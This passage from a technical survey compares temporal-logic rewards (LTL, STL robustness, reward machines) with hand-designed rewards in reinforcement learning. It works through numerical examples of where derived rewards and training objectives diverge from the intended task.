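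In one of their examples, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a loose electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 risk of being disabled. Suppose each completed round is worth 1, the safe round takes 30 steps and the short one 20, the repair takes no time, and the discount factor is 0.99. The safe patrol then earns about 2.8 and the risky one about 3.6, so the risky patrol is better under a plain reward machine. If "keep completing rounds forever" takes precedence, the safe patrol is better, because it satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the risky one with probability only 0.8. The robot that Hahn and colleagues trained on their version of this task learned to avoid the wire.

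They suggest the same approach for the boat in CoastRunners, which would keep the points for hitting targets but require the boat to finish the race eventually. This rules out a boat that circles the lagoon forever, but it allows one that circles for a very long time and then finishes. The paper proves that such objectives may have no best policy. If every "a" earns 1 and every "b" earns 0, and the formula requires infinitely many b's, the agent can always do better by writing a few more a's before the b's. With a discount factor of 0.99, a thousand a's followed by b's earn 99.996 out of a possible 100, and two thousand earn slightly more. In the same way, another lap of the lagoon would always add points without breaking "eventually finish". The designers would also need to choose a deadline.

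Hahn and colleagues combine the two goals into one reward so that a standard algorithm can train the agent. The agent starts in a phase where it collects the ordinary rewards. At each step it has a small chance of moving to a second phase, where the only reward is a large one, f, for reaching the sink state from the earlier construction. The combined reward keeps the sink's parameter ζ and adds f, which sets the weight of the formula relative to the ordinary rewards.

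If f is too small, the agent gives up satisfying the formula to collect ordinary rewards. The paper's proof requires f to exceed roughly the largest possible difference in discounted reward, divided by the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that difference can reach 100, so f must exceed about 1,000 for a gap of 0.1 and about 100,000 for a gap of 0.001. In the experiments, f ranged from 10 to 500. The models had at most 1,254 states, small enough for the researchers to check the learned values against exact solutions.

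The reward f serves the same purpose as the office bonus in the hand-designed coffee reward, which had to exceed about 25.9 before the robot would leave the machine. Hahn and colleagues prove that a large enough f works in every finite environment, provided ζ is then close enough to 1. But the gap that determines how large f must be depends on the transition probabilities, so designers of a new task would have to estimate the gap or try several values of f.

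## Rewards from degrees of satisfaction

Ties between failing runs also slow down learning. An untrained robot rarely completes the coffee task, so a reward given only for satisfying the formula is sparse, providing almost no feedback at first. An automaton can split the task into stages and reward each one, but it is in the same state whether the robot stopped a metre short of the coffee machine or never moved.

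Quantitative semantics give each run a number for how well it satisfies the formula, rather than only a yes or no. A reward based on that number can rank two failing runs, so the robot can improve before it ever succeeds. However, the average of this number is not the probability of satisfying the formula, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Computing robustness

The usual number for STL is robustness. An STL formula combines inequalities over measurements, such as "the distance to the office is below 1 metre". Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules, which start from the inequalities and work outwards:

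| Part of the formula | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| measurement < limit | limit − measurement |
| not a | the robustness of a with its sign reversed |
| a and b | the smaller of the two |
| a or b | the larger of the two |
| always a, within a time window | the smallest robustness of a in the window |
| eventually a, within a time window | the largest robustness of a in the window |

Suppose the robot should come within 1 metre of the office in the first 4 seconds and always stay more than 0.5 metres from a decoration:

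F[0,4] (office distance < 1) ∧ G[0,4] (decoration distance > 0.5)

The numbers in square brackets are the time window. One run might look like this, with distances in metres:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office distance | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 − office distance | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Decoration distance | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Decoration distance − 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

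"Eventually" takes the largest value in its row, 0.6, and "always" takes the smallest in its row, 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of those two, so the run's robustness is 0.2. Because the robustness is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and it would still satisfy it if every distance were off by less than 0.2 metres.

If the robot had stopped after 2 seconds, the office part and the whole formula would both score −1.0. If it had never moved, the formula would score −4.0. A yes-or-no reward would be 0 for both failures, whereas robustness is higher for the one where the robot got closer.

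The robustness score depends only on the requirement with the smallest margin, at the moment when that margin is smallest. In the successful run, this is the gap to the decoration at second 2, so ending 0.1 metres from the office instead of 0.4 would not change the score. Robustness can rank runs that get the same yes-or-no verdict, but it still leaves some improvements unrewarded.

### A high average with frequent failures

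Suppose an erratic policy has a robustness of +10 in 40% of its runs and −1 in the other 60%, while a steady policy has +0.5 in every run. Their expected robustness is

erratic = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

steady = 0.5

Training for expected robustness favours the erratic policy, which satisfies the formula 40% of the time, over the steady one, which always satisfies it. This is a translation mismatch even though the reward is derived directly from the formula. Wide margins in some runs make up for failures in others, much as frequent accepting visits made up for a lower chance of success in the early LTL rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to train on expected robustness for this reason in their 2026 paper on STL.

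Capping the score helps in this example. With a cap of 0.5, the erratic policy averages −0.4 and the steady one still averages 0.5. But if the erratic policy's failures miss by only 0.01 and the steady policy's margin is only 0.1, the erratic policy averages about 0.19 and again scores higher. The right cap depends on the margins available in the environment, so designers have another number to tune.

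*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the probability that a run's margin reaches a chosen threshold δ as its objective, instead of the average margin. The paper uses temporal robustness, a margin in time, but the same idea works for distances. With δ = 0.3, the steady policy scores 1 and the erratic one 0.4. With δ = 1, the steady policy scores 0 and the erratic one still scores 0.4, so which policy scores higher depends on the threshold. The threshold at least has a plain meaning, since it is the margin the designers require.

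There is also evidence for expected robustness. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) trained agents on two simulated robot-navigation tasks, either for satisfaction probability or for expected robustness. They report that, with few training episodes, training for robustness sometimes gave better results on both measures. They also prove that, for "eventually" formulas in a certain class of systems, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability.

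These results are compatible with the erratic policy example. The example concerns the best policy for each objective, whereas the simulations measured what an algorithm found in limited time. A denser reward can help the algorithm get closer to the best policy for its objective, and this gain can outweigh the loss from the translation mismatch. The advantage should shrink with longer training, which gives the algorithm more time to exploit the mismatch.

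Jones and colleagues give another argument for robustness. When no policy can satisfy a formula, maximising satisfaction probability may return any policy, while maximising robustness returns one that comes as close as possible to satisfying it.

However, the choice of units affects which failed run counts as closer to satisfying the formula. Suppose the only route to the office passes 0.1 metres from the decoration. A robot that takes it misses the required gap by 0.4 metres and scores −0.4. One that stops 2 metres from the office scores −1.0, so taking the route is better. If the designers had measured only the gap in centimetres, taking the route would score −40 and stopping would be better. The change of units doesn't affect which runs satisfy the formula, but it reverses the ranking of these two failures. Choosing a scale for each measurement therefore weights the requirements, even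 though the formula contains no explicit weights.

### Dependence on the whole run

Robustness is also awkward to use as a reward. If the robot had passed the decoration at 0.3 metres instead of 0.7 and then reached the same spot near the office, its run would have scored −0.2 instead of 0.2. A reward based only on position can't account for this difference, so robustness isn't a Markovian reward.

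Aksaray and colleagues explain that the right action can also depend on the time left. A robot that has to visit a region before a deadline may move away from it early, but must head straight for it when time is short. Robustness also differs in form from the sum of rewards that standard algorithms maximise. It is built from minima and maxima, and has no definite value until the run is long enough to evaluate the formula.

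They treat the last τ states as a single state, where τ is the number needed to check the inner part of the formula. They then replace the objective with an approximation that provides a reward after every action, and derive bounds on the resulting error. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with τ, so later methods try to store less. For example, a robot on 20 squares with four possible moves per step has at most 20 × 4⁴ = 5,120 histories of five states, but the limit for 30 states is 20 × 4²⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁸.

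### Adding up margins step by step

Many formulas can be evaluated by storing only the lowest and highest values so far. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, do this for a quantitative version of LTLf in which every proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the minimum, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, and "not a" is 1 minus the value of a. Their software turns a formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that hold the running minima and maxima. At each step the agent gets a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight chosen by the designers. Once a safety formula is violated, the monitor instead outputs a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run.

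The paper proves that the register holds the correct value of the formula at every step. But the agent maximises the sum of these values, and the policy with the highest sum may not have the highest final value. Suppose the formula is "eventually office" and its degree of truth measures how close the robot is to the office. Over 100 steps without discounting, a robot that immediately gets to 0.8 and stops there earns 80. A robot that scores 0 for 50 steps, then reaches the office and scores 1 for the remaining 50, earns 50. Training therefore favours the first robot, even though it never reaches the office.

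The registers may also leave part of the history problem unsolved. As the paper defines it, the state available to the agent includes the monitor's state but not the register values. Two runs could then reach the same combined state with different maxima in their registers and get different rewards for the same move.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared quantitative monitors with Boolean ones, whose output depends only on whether the formula holds, in 12 simulated environments. They scored each episode by "task completion", a separate hand-written measure hidden from the agent, and averaged it over the whole of training. The quantitative monitor scored higher in 11 environments. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm upwards, the scores were 94.8% and 4.8%, and on Pendulum they were 72.1% and 45.0%. In six of the other nine wins the gap was under 3 percentage points. (The environments'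 own hand-written rewards beat both monitors in nine of the 12.)

Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, is the exception to the paper's claim that quantitative monitors consistently match or outperform Boolean ones. The Boolean monitor scored 62.2% and the quantitative one 59.0%. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that in small grid worlds, distance measures can ignore obstacles and lead the agent into the wrong area. A dense reward helps only if higher values usually mean progress.

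The evaluation may also favour quantitative rewards. The extended version of Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) gives the details for Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole and move to a goal. The Boolean proposition "balanced" is true up to a tilt of 0.209 radians, while the quantitative one falls steadily from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at that limit. A pole tilted by 0.2 radians therefore counts as fully balanced in Boolean training but scores only 0.04 in quantitative training. Task completion is the average of the quantitative "balanced" and "reach goal" values, so policies score higher for keeping the pole more upright, although the Boolean formula only requires the tilt to stay within the limit. Adalat and Belardinelli measure progress on the tasks but do not report how often the trained policies satisfied their formulas.

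Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, need no history at all. They first compute a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. When the tube is a moving ball, the reward at each step is proportional to

radius − distance from the centre

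The reward is positive inside the tube and negative outside. It depends only on the current state and the time, so adding a clock to the state makes the reward Markovian.

Staying inside the tube guarantees that a run satisfies the formula, but an agent that maximises total reward may still leave the tube. With a tube radius of 1 metre, a run of 20 steps and no discounting, a robot that follows the centre for 19 steps and is 1.5 metres from it for one step earns 19 − 0.5 = 18.5. A robot that is always 0.8 metres from the centre earns 20 × 0.2 = 4. Training favours the first run, which leaves the tube, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula. The tube also commits the agent to one way of doing the task, because a run outside it earns a negative reward even if it satisfies the formula.

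A brief departure of this kind occurred in one of the paper's three case studies. A cart had to swing up a pole within 5 seconds, keep it within 15° of vertical, and be between 4 and 5 metres along the track from second 10 to second 12. During those two seconds, the cart's position went slightly outside the tube. Jagabathula and colleagues say the cart still satisfied the formula, and they present its recovery as an advantage over analytical controllers, which can fail completely after such a departure. They acknowledge that leaving the tube could mean a collision in a safety-critical setting.

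In the other case studies, a wheeled robot visited two regions on schedule while avoiding obstacles, and a simulated spacecraft completed a rendezvous within its actuator limits, which an earlier analytical controller had exceeded. Training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The paper compares its approach with other learning methods only through a checklist of features. It reports no satisfaction rates or repeated training runs, so the results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

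### Tracking deadlines with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues return to satisfaction probability as the training objective and use a reward machine for memory. An ordinary automaton can record that a visit happened, but checking a rule such as "after visiting a target, return to the centre within 30 steps" also requires the time since the visit, so their machine includes a clock. Each visit starts a new copy of the relevant part of the automaton with its clock at zero, and the formula holds only if every copy succeeds. The memory is a list of copies with their clock readings, which is usually much shorter than the full history.

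Their rewards follow the scheme with two discount factors described earlier, averaged over the copies. Margins are treated as if the sensors were noisy, so a position near the boundary counts as inside only with some probability. In the paper's worked example, the target region runs from 3 to 5. A position of 3 counts as inside with probability 0.5, a position of 3.1 with probability 0.6, and a position well inside with probability 1. Once a run is clearly inside, a larger margin adds no reward, so a few very wide margins cannot offset many failures.

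The guarantee is narrower than those for LTL. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the theorem does not cover tasks where no policy can earn the maximum. In those tasks, averaging over copies could give a higher return to a policy that satisfies the formula less often. Suppose a formula has two equally weighted obligations. A policy that always meets one and never the other would earn about 0.5 and never satisfy the formula. A policy that meets both in 40% of runs, and fails both straight away in the rest, would earn about 0.4 and satisfy the formula 40% of the time.

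Bozkurt and colleagues tested the machine in five simulated control environments, from a cart with a pole to a many-jointed robotic hand. In each, the formula depended on a single position, x. The easier task was to reach x > 3, then x < −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The harder task also required returning to the centre, between −2 and 2, within 30 steps of visiting either target. The highest possible robustness was 1.5, which requires turning round at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the edge of each target and the unsafe region.

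The baselines trained on robustness computed at every step. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x as extra input, and another used a recurrent neural network, which learns to summarize the past. All methods trained for 400,000 steps with the same learning algorithm and five random seeds each.

On the easier task, policies trained with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. They beat the baselines in every environment except Fetch, a robot-arm environment where the baselines were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine's policies were optimal or close to it. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final rates. It also smooths the curves with a filter that takes the maximum of neighbouring values, which makes methods with fluctuating performance look better.

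Without the simulated noise, the machine did not take margins into account. This version usually had nearly the same satisfaction rate but lower robustness, so degrees of satisfaction added safety margin here but did little to raise the satisfaction rate.

Why the machine beat the baselines is less clear, because they differed from it in both reward and type of memory. A baseline with the machine's memory and a robustness reward would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. The experiments also set both discount factors to 0.99, whereas the theory relies on their being different, so the high satisfaction rates found in testing do not follow from the theorem.

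The robustness averages also need careful reading, because Bozkurt and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero before averaging to stop a few very large violations from dominating. A narrow miss and a disastrous failure therefore both count as zero, and the erratic policy's average would rise from 3.4 to 4. The satisfaction rate, which they also report, still shows how often a policy fails.

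### Separate formulas for training and testing

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) instead use STL formulas to determine when a reward machine changes state. Designers draw the machine and choose its rewards by hand. Because a run is still in progress during training, the software computes an interval that must contain the final robustness. In the office example, the interval after 2 seconds is −1.0 to 0.2. The gap to the decoration has already limited the robustness to at most 0.2, and the robot has come close enough to the office to rule out anything below −1.0. The machine changes state when one end of the interval passes a chosen threshold.

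A formula can help an agent learn even when it doesn't describe the goal. In one task from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed near A and kept receiving 2 per step. The best policy for this reward goes on to B, so these agents had failed to learn what the reward favoured. The researchers added an STL formula that describes being stuck as staying on A's side of the track for 300 consecutive steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200, and ended the episode when it became true. Without the formula, some of the 10 trained agents levelled off at a total reward of about 800. With it, all 10 reached about 3,000. The designers had to know about this failure to write the formula.

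In a grid world where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, they trained the same learning algorithm with and without the machine. Without it, the agent apparently learned from the environment's own reward for opening the door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average scores over five trainings were 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without. The 0.20 average and its reported spread match what one success in five trainings would produce. On a 7 × 7 grid, both averaged 0.97. The machine rewards the agent for picking up the key, and this extra feedback probably explains the difference on large grids.

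Gómez Ruiz and colleagues reserve long formulas for evaluation and recommend short ones for training, because the robustness of a long formula provides little information until the run is nearly over. In their motorway simulation, the training machine penalises the car for spending 10 steps outside the right-hand lane. To pass the test, the car must at some point stay in that lane for 15 steps. A car that moved into the right-hand lane for one step after every nine steps outside it would never be penalised and would always fail the test. They don't report this behaviour, and performance on the test formulas improved during training. But how often cars passed the right-lane test depended on the size of the penalty. Although both objectives are written in temporal logic, they differ, and designers have to tune the training objective until it produces good results on the evaluation objective.

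## Experiments that compare temporal-logic rewards with hand-designed ones

A direct way to compare the two kinds of reward is to train the same algorithm on each, in the same environment, and test the resulting policies in the same way. Published results differ on which kind does better, partly because the studies use different tests and partly because their hand-designed rewards vary in quality.

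### A robot arm and a toaster

In an early comparison, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) wrote their tasks in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). TLTL applies to finite runs and has a robustness score like STL's, but doesn't require a time limit on every operator. The agent got one reward per run, equal to the robustness of the whole run.

They first used a simulated arm with three joints that moves in a plane. In the first task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

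F G (goal distance < 0.2) ∧ G (outside both obstacles)

The researchers compared this formula with two hand-written rewards. The discrete one gave 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The continuous one subtracted c₁ times the distance to the goal and added c₂ times the summed distances to the obstacles. The researchers ran a grid search over the coefficients and reported the best result. They trained each version with four random seeds and scored every policy by the formula's robustness.

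On this task, the tuned continuous reward did about as well as the temporal-logic formula. In the second task, the arm had to visit red, green and blue goals in that order while avoiding three obstacles. The formula did much better on this task, and the discrete reward was too sparse to produce a useful policy.

A grid search adjusts a reward's weights but not its form, and the form of the continuous reward looks faulty in the second task. It subtracts c₁ times the distance to the next goal and adds c₂ times the distances to the other two, so touching the red goal makes the distance to green the new penalty. Suppose the goals are 3 units apart, c₁ is 1, c₂ is 0.5, and there are no obstacles. Then the reward per step is about

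just outside the red goal = −0.2 + 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 2.8

just after touching it = −3 + 0.5 × (0 + 3) = −1.5

When the arm gets close to green, its reward climbs back only to about 2.8. With these terms alone, it does best to wait beside the red goal, like the robot that never leaves the coffee machine. Changing the weights doesn't help in a symmetrical layout, because the maximum reward is the same at each stage and the arm loses reward moving between them. This may be why the baseline did worse, but Li and colleagues' layout may have been less symmetrical.

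They then trained a real Baxter robot to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid hitting the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The hand-designed reward penalised distance from the slot, rewarded distance from the toaster, and penalised an open gripper until the hand had come within 3 centimetres of the slot and a closed gripper after that. The researchers tuned the three coefficients by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was not feasible.

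Training took 80 updates of 10 runs each, or about 80 minutes of robot motion. Each final policy then had ten trials. The one trained on the formula succeeded in all of them, while the other had not learned when to open the gripper. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

The units may explain the failure. Gripper positions run from 0 to 100, while distances are in metres. If the coefficients were equal, one step with the gripper still closed near the slot would incur a penalty of 100, as much as 3,333 steps spent 3 centimetres from the slot's centre. An episode lasts 100 steps, so the robot would earn more reward by staying outside the 3-centimetre zone than by risking opening the gripper late. Li and colleagues also blame the coefficients. For example, if the coefficient for reaching the slot is too high, the robot neglects the gripper and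 the obstacles.

The formula had a similar problem with units, which Li and colleagues solved by rescaling the gripper's robustness by hand. Liao considers this manual balancing a drawback of the method in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*. Both the formula and the hand-designed reward therefore needed tuning, although the formula had fewer numbers to tune.

### Scoring with the training formula

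In their learning curves, Li and colleagues measure every policy by the formula's robustness, which favours the one agent trained to maximise it. Measuring by the hand-designed reward would instead favour an agent trained on that reward. The robot that hoards coffee scores higher on the +1/+10 reward than the one that delivers it, but this isn't evidence that the reward is a good one.

Li and colleagues chose robustness because a run with positive robustness is certain to satisfy the formula, whereas the meaning of the hand-written rewards depends on their coefficients. That is a good reason to test with robustness rather than either hand-written reward, but it doesn't show whether the formula matches the intent.

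In the three-goal task, there is reason to doubt that it does. The formula includes this clause for each goal:

G (at goal → X G ¬at goal)

Li and colleagues describe the clause's purpose as "don't revisit goals". Taken literally, it requires the arm's tip to be outside a goal one step after being inside it, and to stay outside from then on. An arm that takes two steps to cross a goal breaks this rule, even if it never comes back. The agent trained on robustness gets feedback about the rule and can learn to clip the edge of each goal. The other agents are tested on the same rule without having had that feedback.

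Average robustness can also understate how often a policy succeeds. In the first task, a run can't score above 0.2, but it can score far below zero. A policy that succeeds with a score of 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and fails with a score of −2 in the tenth averages −0.11, so its curve looks like that of a policy that usually fails. The ten toast trials are better evidence of how often a policy succeeds, because their result is a count of successes.

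### Five control tasks with a separate score

A fairer test would use a measure that no agent trained on. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) built one to evaluate their method, HPRS, in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*. The designers sort a task's requirements into three classes. Safety requirements must always hold, the single target must be reached (or reached and kept), and comfort requirements should hold as often as possible. For a car on a track, safety means never touching the walls, the target is one full lap, and the five comfort requirements cover speed, steering and position on the track.

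HPRS gives each requirement a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. The potential Ψ is a sum over the requirements, in which each score is first multiplied by the scores of all the requirements in more important classes. Suppose the car is halfway round without a collision, fully meets three comfort requirements, and scores 0.5 on the other two. Then

Ψ = 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3.5

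If the car hits a wall, the safety score and every term multiplied by it become 0, so Ψ drops to 0. The reward for each step is the change in Ψ, plus 1 if the target holds.

To compare policies, Berducci and colleagues score each run by

F = safety + ½ × target + ¼ × comfort

where the first two terms are 0 or 1 and the third is the average share of steps on which the comfort requirements hold. A score of at least 1 means the run was safe, and a score of at least 1.5 means it was safe and reached the target. No agent trained on F.

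The hand-designed rewards were the environments' original ones, written by experts. Two other rewards were based on temporal logic. One was TLTL robustness, as in Li and colleagues' work, and the other was BHNR, which computes STL robustness over a sliding window of recent states. The last baseline was a weighted sum of the requirements, with the largest weight on safety and the smallest on comfort. Berducci and colleagues used the same algorithm to train with each reward, plotted learning curves over 10 seeds, and tested each policy in 50 random episodes. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe and reached the target.

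| Task | Expert reward | HPRS | TLTL | BHNR | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive one lap | 74 | 73 | 32 | 0 | 75 |
| Follow another car | 97 | 99 | 12 | 0 | 81 |
| Land a spacecraft near an obstacle | 72 | 91 | 0 | 49 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 99 | 96 | 45 | 0 | 43 |
| Two-legged walker, holes and obstacles | 29 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The expert reward beat both rewards computed from a single temporal-logic formula on all five tasks. It did slightly better than HPRS on two tasks, slightly worse on one and much worse on two. Hand-written rewards also did better in most of Adalat and Belardinelli's comparisons, which used a separate measure too.

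Agents trained with TLTL usually failed by doing too little. On the rough ground, the TLTL walker was safe in 98% of runs but finished none of them. Berducci and colleagues explain that when one formula covers many requirements, the dominant requirement can hide the rest, because robustness depends only on the lowest score.

TLTL rewards did better than hand-designed rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments but worse in Berducci and colleagues'. The learning algorithm may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues used one that evaluates whole runs, which suits a reward that arrives only at the end. They also ran their hand-designed rewards with a step-by-step version of that algorithm, which helped only a little. Berducci and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which learns from individual steps, making it harder to link a final reward to the actions that earned it. Their tasks also had more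 requirements, and the expert rewards they used were probably better than the ones Li and colleagues wrote for comparison.

F is only partly independent of HPRS, because Berducci and colleagues built it from the same list of requirements, with the same order of importance. This hardly matters for safety and reaching the target, which any designer of these tasks would want. It matters more for comfort, because the expert rewards weren't written with this list in mind. When comfort counts as well, HPRS leads on four of the five tasks (by 44% to 17% on the rough ground, for example), and some of that lead may come from sharing its requirements with F.

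Another weakness of the lander comparison is that the experts had written their reward for the original game, but the researchers added an obstacle near the landing pad and assumed unlimited fuel. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same kind of score to compare HPRS with two earlier temporal-logic rewards, on a cart with a pole and on the walker.

When Berducci and colleagues removed the comfort requirements from HPRS in the driving task, the share of steps with smooth control fell from 70% to 32%, and the share within the speed limit fell from 99% to 36%. Their theory doesn't predict these drops. They prove that the shaping preserves the best policy of the base reward, which depends only on the target. If so, the comfort requirements can't affect which policy is best.

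One explanation is that training stopped before reaching the best policy. Another is that the shaping wasn't neutral. The proof assumes no discounting, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, for which the neutral form is 0.99Ψ(new) − Ψ(old). The form they used can be split into two parts:

Ψ(new) − Ψ(old) = [0.99Ψ(new) − Ψ(old)] + 0.01Ψ(new)

The last term is a small extra reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential, and comfort raises the potential. If this extra reward is the cause, the trained cars drove comfortably because the training objective differed from the one in the proof in a way that happened to favor what the designers wanted.

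### Comparisons among formula-derived rewards

Other studies mainly compare temporal-logic methods with each other. They can show which derived reward works better, but not whether a good hand-designed reward would have worked better than all of them.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced the specification language SPECTRL in 2019. It translates a task into a monitor that tracks subtasks, gives the agent memory, and adds intermediate rewards. According to Liao, SPECTRL converged better in experiments than Li and colleagues' method, but only in simpler simulations.

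Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for moving through the automaton towards completion. They show by example that this can go wrong. An agent in a grid has to collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The discount factor is 0.9, an episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each flag collected on the way to completion earns 1. The researchers compare three policies:

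- The first collects the nearer blue flag in 10 steps but runs out of time before reaching the orange one. It earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.
- The second collects the orange flag in 16 steps and another blue one 4 steps later, which completes the task. It earns 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34.
- The third walks straight into the yellow flag in 5 steps, which ends the episode. It earns 0.

The reward comes from the formula, but it gives the incomplete run a higher return than the complete one. Kwon and colleagues then add a small penalty for every step without progress. The returns become −1.15, −1.33 and −0.69, so the agent maximizes its return by failing as quickly as possible to avoid further penalties.

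To fix this, they adjust the reward during training. If the success rate is below a threshold after a set number of episodes, the software increases the rewards for stages the agent hasn't yet completed. In the example, one update raises the reward for the final flag from 1 to 101. The complete run is then worth 0.9¹⁵ + 101 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.9, well above the value of the alternative. Designers do something similar when they notice a robot looping and raise the delivery bonus, but here the software makes the change based on the success rate.

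The paper proves that, after enough updates, at least one optimal policy for the reward makes the furthest possible progress through the task. Progress means the furthest stage a policy has any chance of reaching, so a policy that finishes in one run out of a hundred counts as having reached the end. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a high probability of satisfying the specification.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in an office grid, a taxi grid, a box of floating balls, and a simulated running robot. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version, and one where part of the task was impossible. They compared the method mainly with three learning methods for reward machines, all with potential-based shaping, and ran 10 trials of each method. They measured performance by the success rate and by a hand-written test reward of 1 for each subgoal.

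The adaptive rewards generally did better. Their clearest advantage was on the impossible tasks, where every policy has a success rate of zero and only the subgoal score can distinguish between policies. That score measures partial progress, which the adaptive rewards are designed to encourage and an all-or-nothing formula does not count. In the noisy office, two of the reward-machine methods outperformed the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent chose the nearer coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

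Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, specify each task as a tree whose leaves are STL formulas and whose branches combine them, for example "first this, then that" or "at least two of these three". Their software computes a reward from the change in the tree's robustness. It also derives a curriculum in which the agent trains on the leaves before it attempts the whole task. They trained with 20 seeds per method on six small tasks, four in a grid and two in a continuous plane, and measured how often the trained policy satisfied the full specification.

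On the hardest task, reaching a point in the plane while avoiding hazards, their method succeeded in 64% of runs. A method that uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton succeeded in 14%, and the other four methods in 0%. Results for their method varied widely across the 20 trained policies. Eight satisfied the specification in at least 90% of episodes, and two never did. On the simpler tasks of visiting places in order or repeatedly, ordinary STL shaping did just as well.

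The only baseline that didn't need a formula gave a reward of 1 for completing the task. It reached 38% on the grid version of the hazard task and almost 0% on the multi-stage tasks. This confirms that dense feedback helps, but hand-designed rewards normally provide it too.

The SPECTRL baseline in Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's comparison may also have been weaker than the original SPECTRL. They describe its reward as sparse, and the baseline's average matched that of the plain completion reward on five of the six tasks. Liao, however, describes SPECTRL as using shaping to make rewards denser, and Kwon and colleagues also say it gives intermediate rewards.

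The paper's own method derives the reward from a specification but still has several parameters to tune, and the best choice of weights depended on the environment. In the plane, the satisfaction rate was 64% with a safety-penalty weight of 0.5, 20% with a weight of 0.1, and 72% with a weight of 1. In the grid, the same changes made no difference, because a collision ended the episode before the penalty could apply.

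The paper also proves that the training return gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. If we ignore discounting and penalties, the bound is the policy's expected robustness divided by the highest robustness any run can have. The erratic policy from the discussion of robustness averages 3.4 out of a maximum robustness of 10, so its bound is 34%, close to its true satisfaction probability of 40%. The steady policy averages 0.5, so its bound is only 5%, although it satisfies the formula every time. Both bounds are correct, but a designer who relied on them would choose the erratic policy. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that the bound is loose when outcomes are random.

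### Formulas as advice

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) keeps the hand-designed reward as the objective and uses a temporal-logic formula only to supply a potential, which can help the agent learn. The tasks never end, so the agent maximises the average reward per step.

One of their agents is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for finding rubbish. Someone who knows that most of the rubbish appears in the kitchen adds the advice G kitchen, "always stay in the kitchen". The software gives a potential of 1 to actions that carry no risk of breaking this rule. Other actions get a potential of roughly minus the distance to the kitchen. As with other potential-based shaping, the robot regains any reward it lost by leaving the kitchen when it comes back, so the average reward doesn't change.

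The potential here can depend on the action as well as the state, so it offsets the learned values by different amounts for different actions. The software therefore adds the potential back before it picks the action with the highest value. Jiang and colleagues prove that this recovers the best policy for the original reward, whichever formula is used.

The experiments compared three versions of the same learning algorithm: one with this shaping, one without any advice, and one with a shield, which blocks every action that could break the formula. Results for the sweeping task are averages over 100 runs. When rubbish appeared only in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the start and the shaped one soon caught up, while the robot without advice learned much more slowly. When rubbish also appeared in the corridor, the advice was wrong. The shielded robot never found the rubbish in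 the corridor, but the shaped robot learned to sweep there too and, early in training, did better than the robot without advice.

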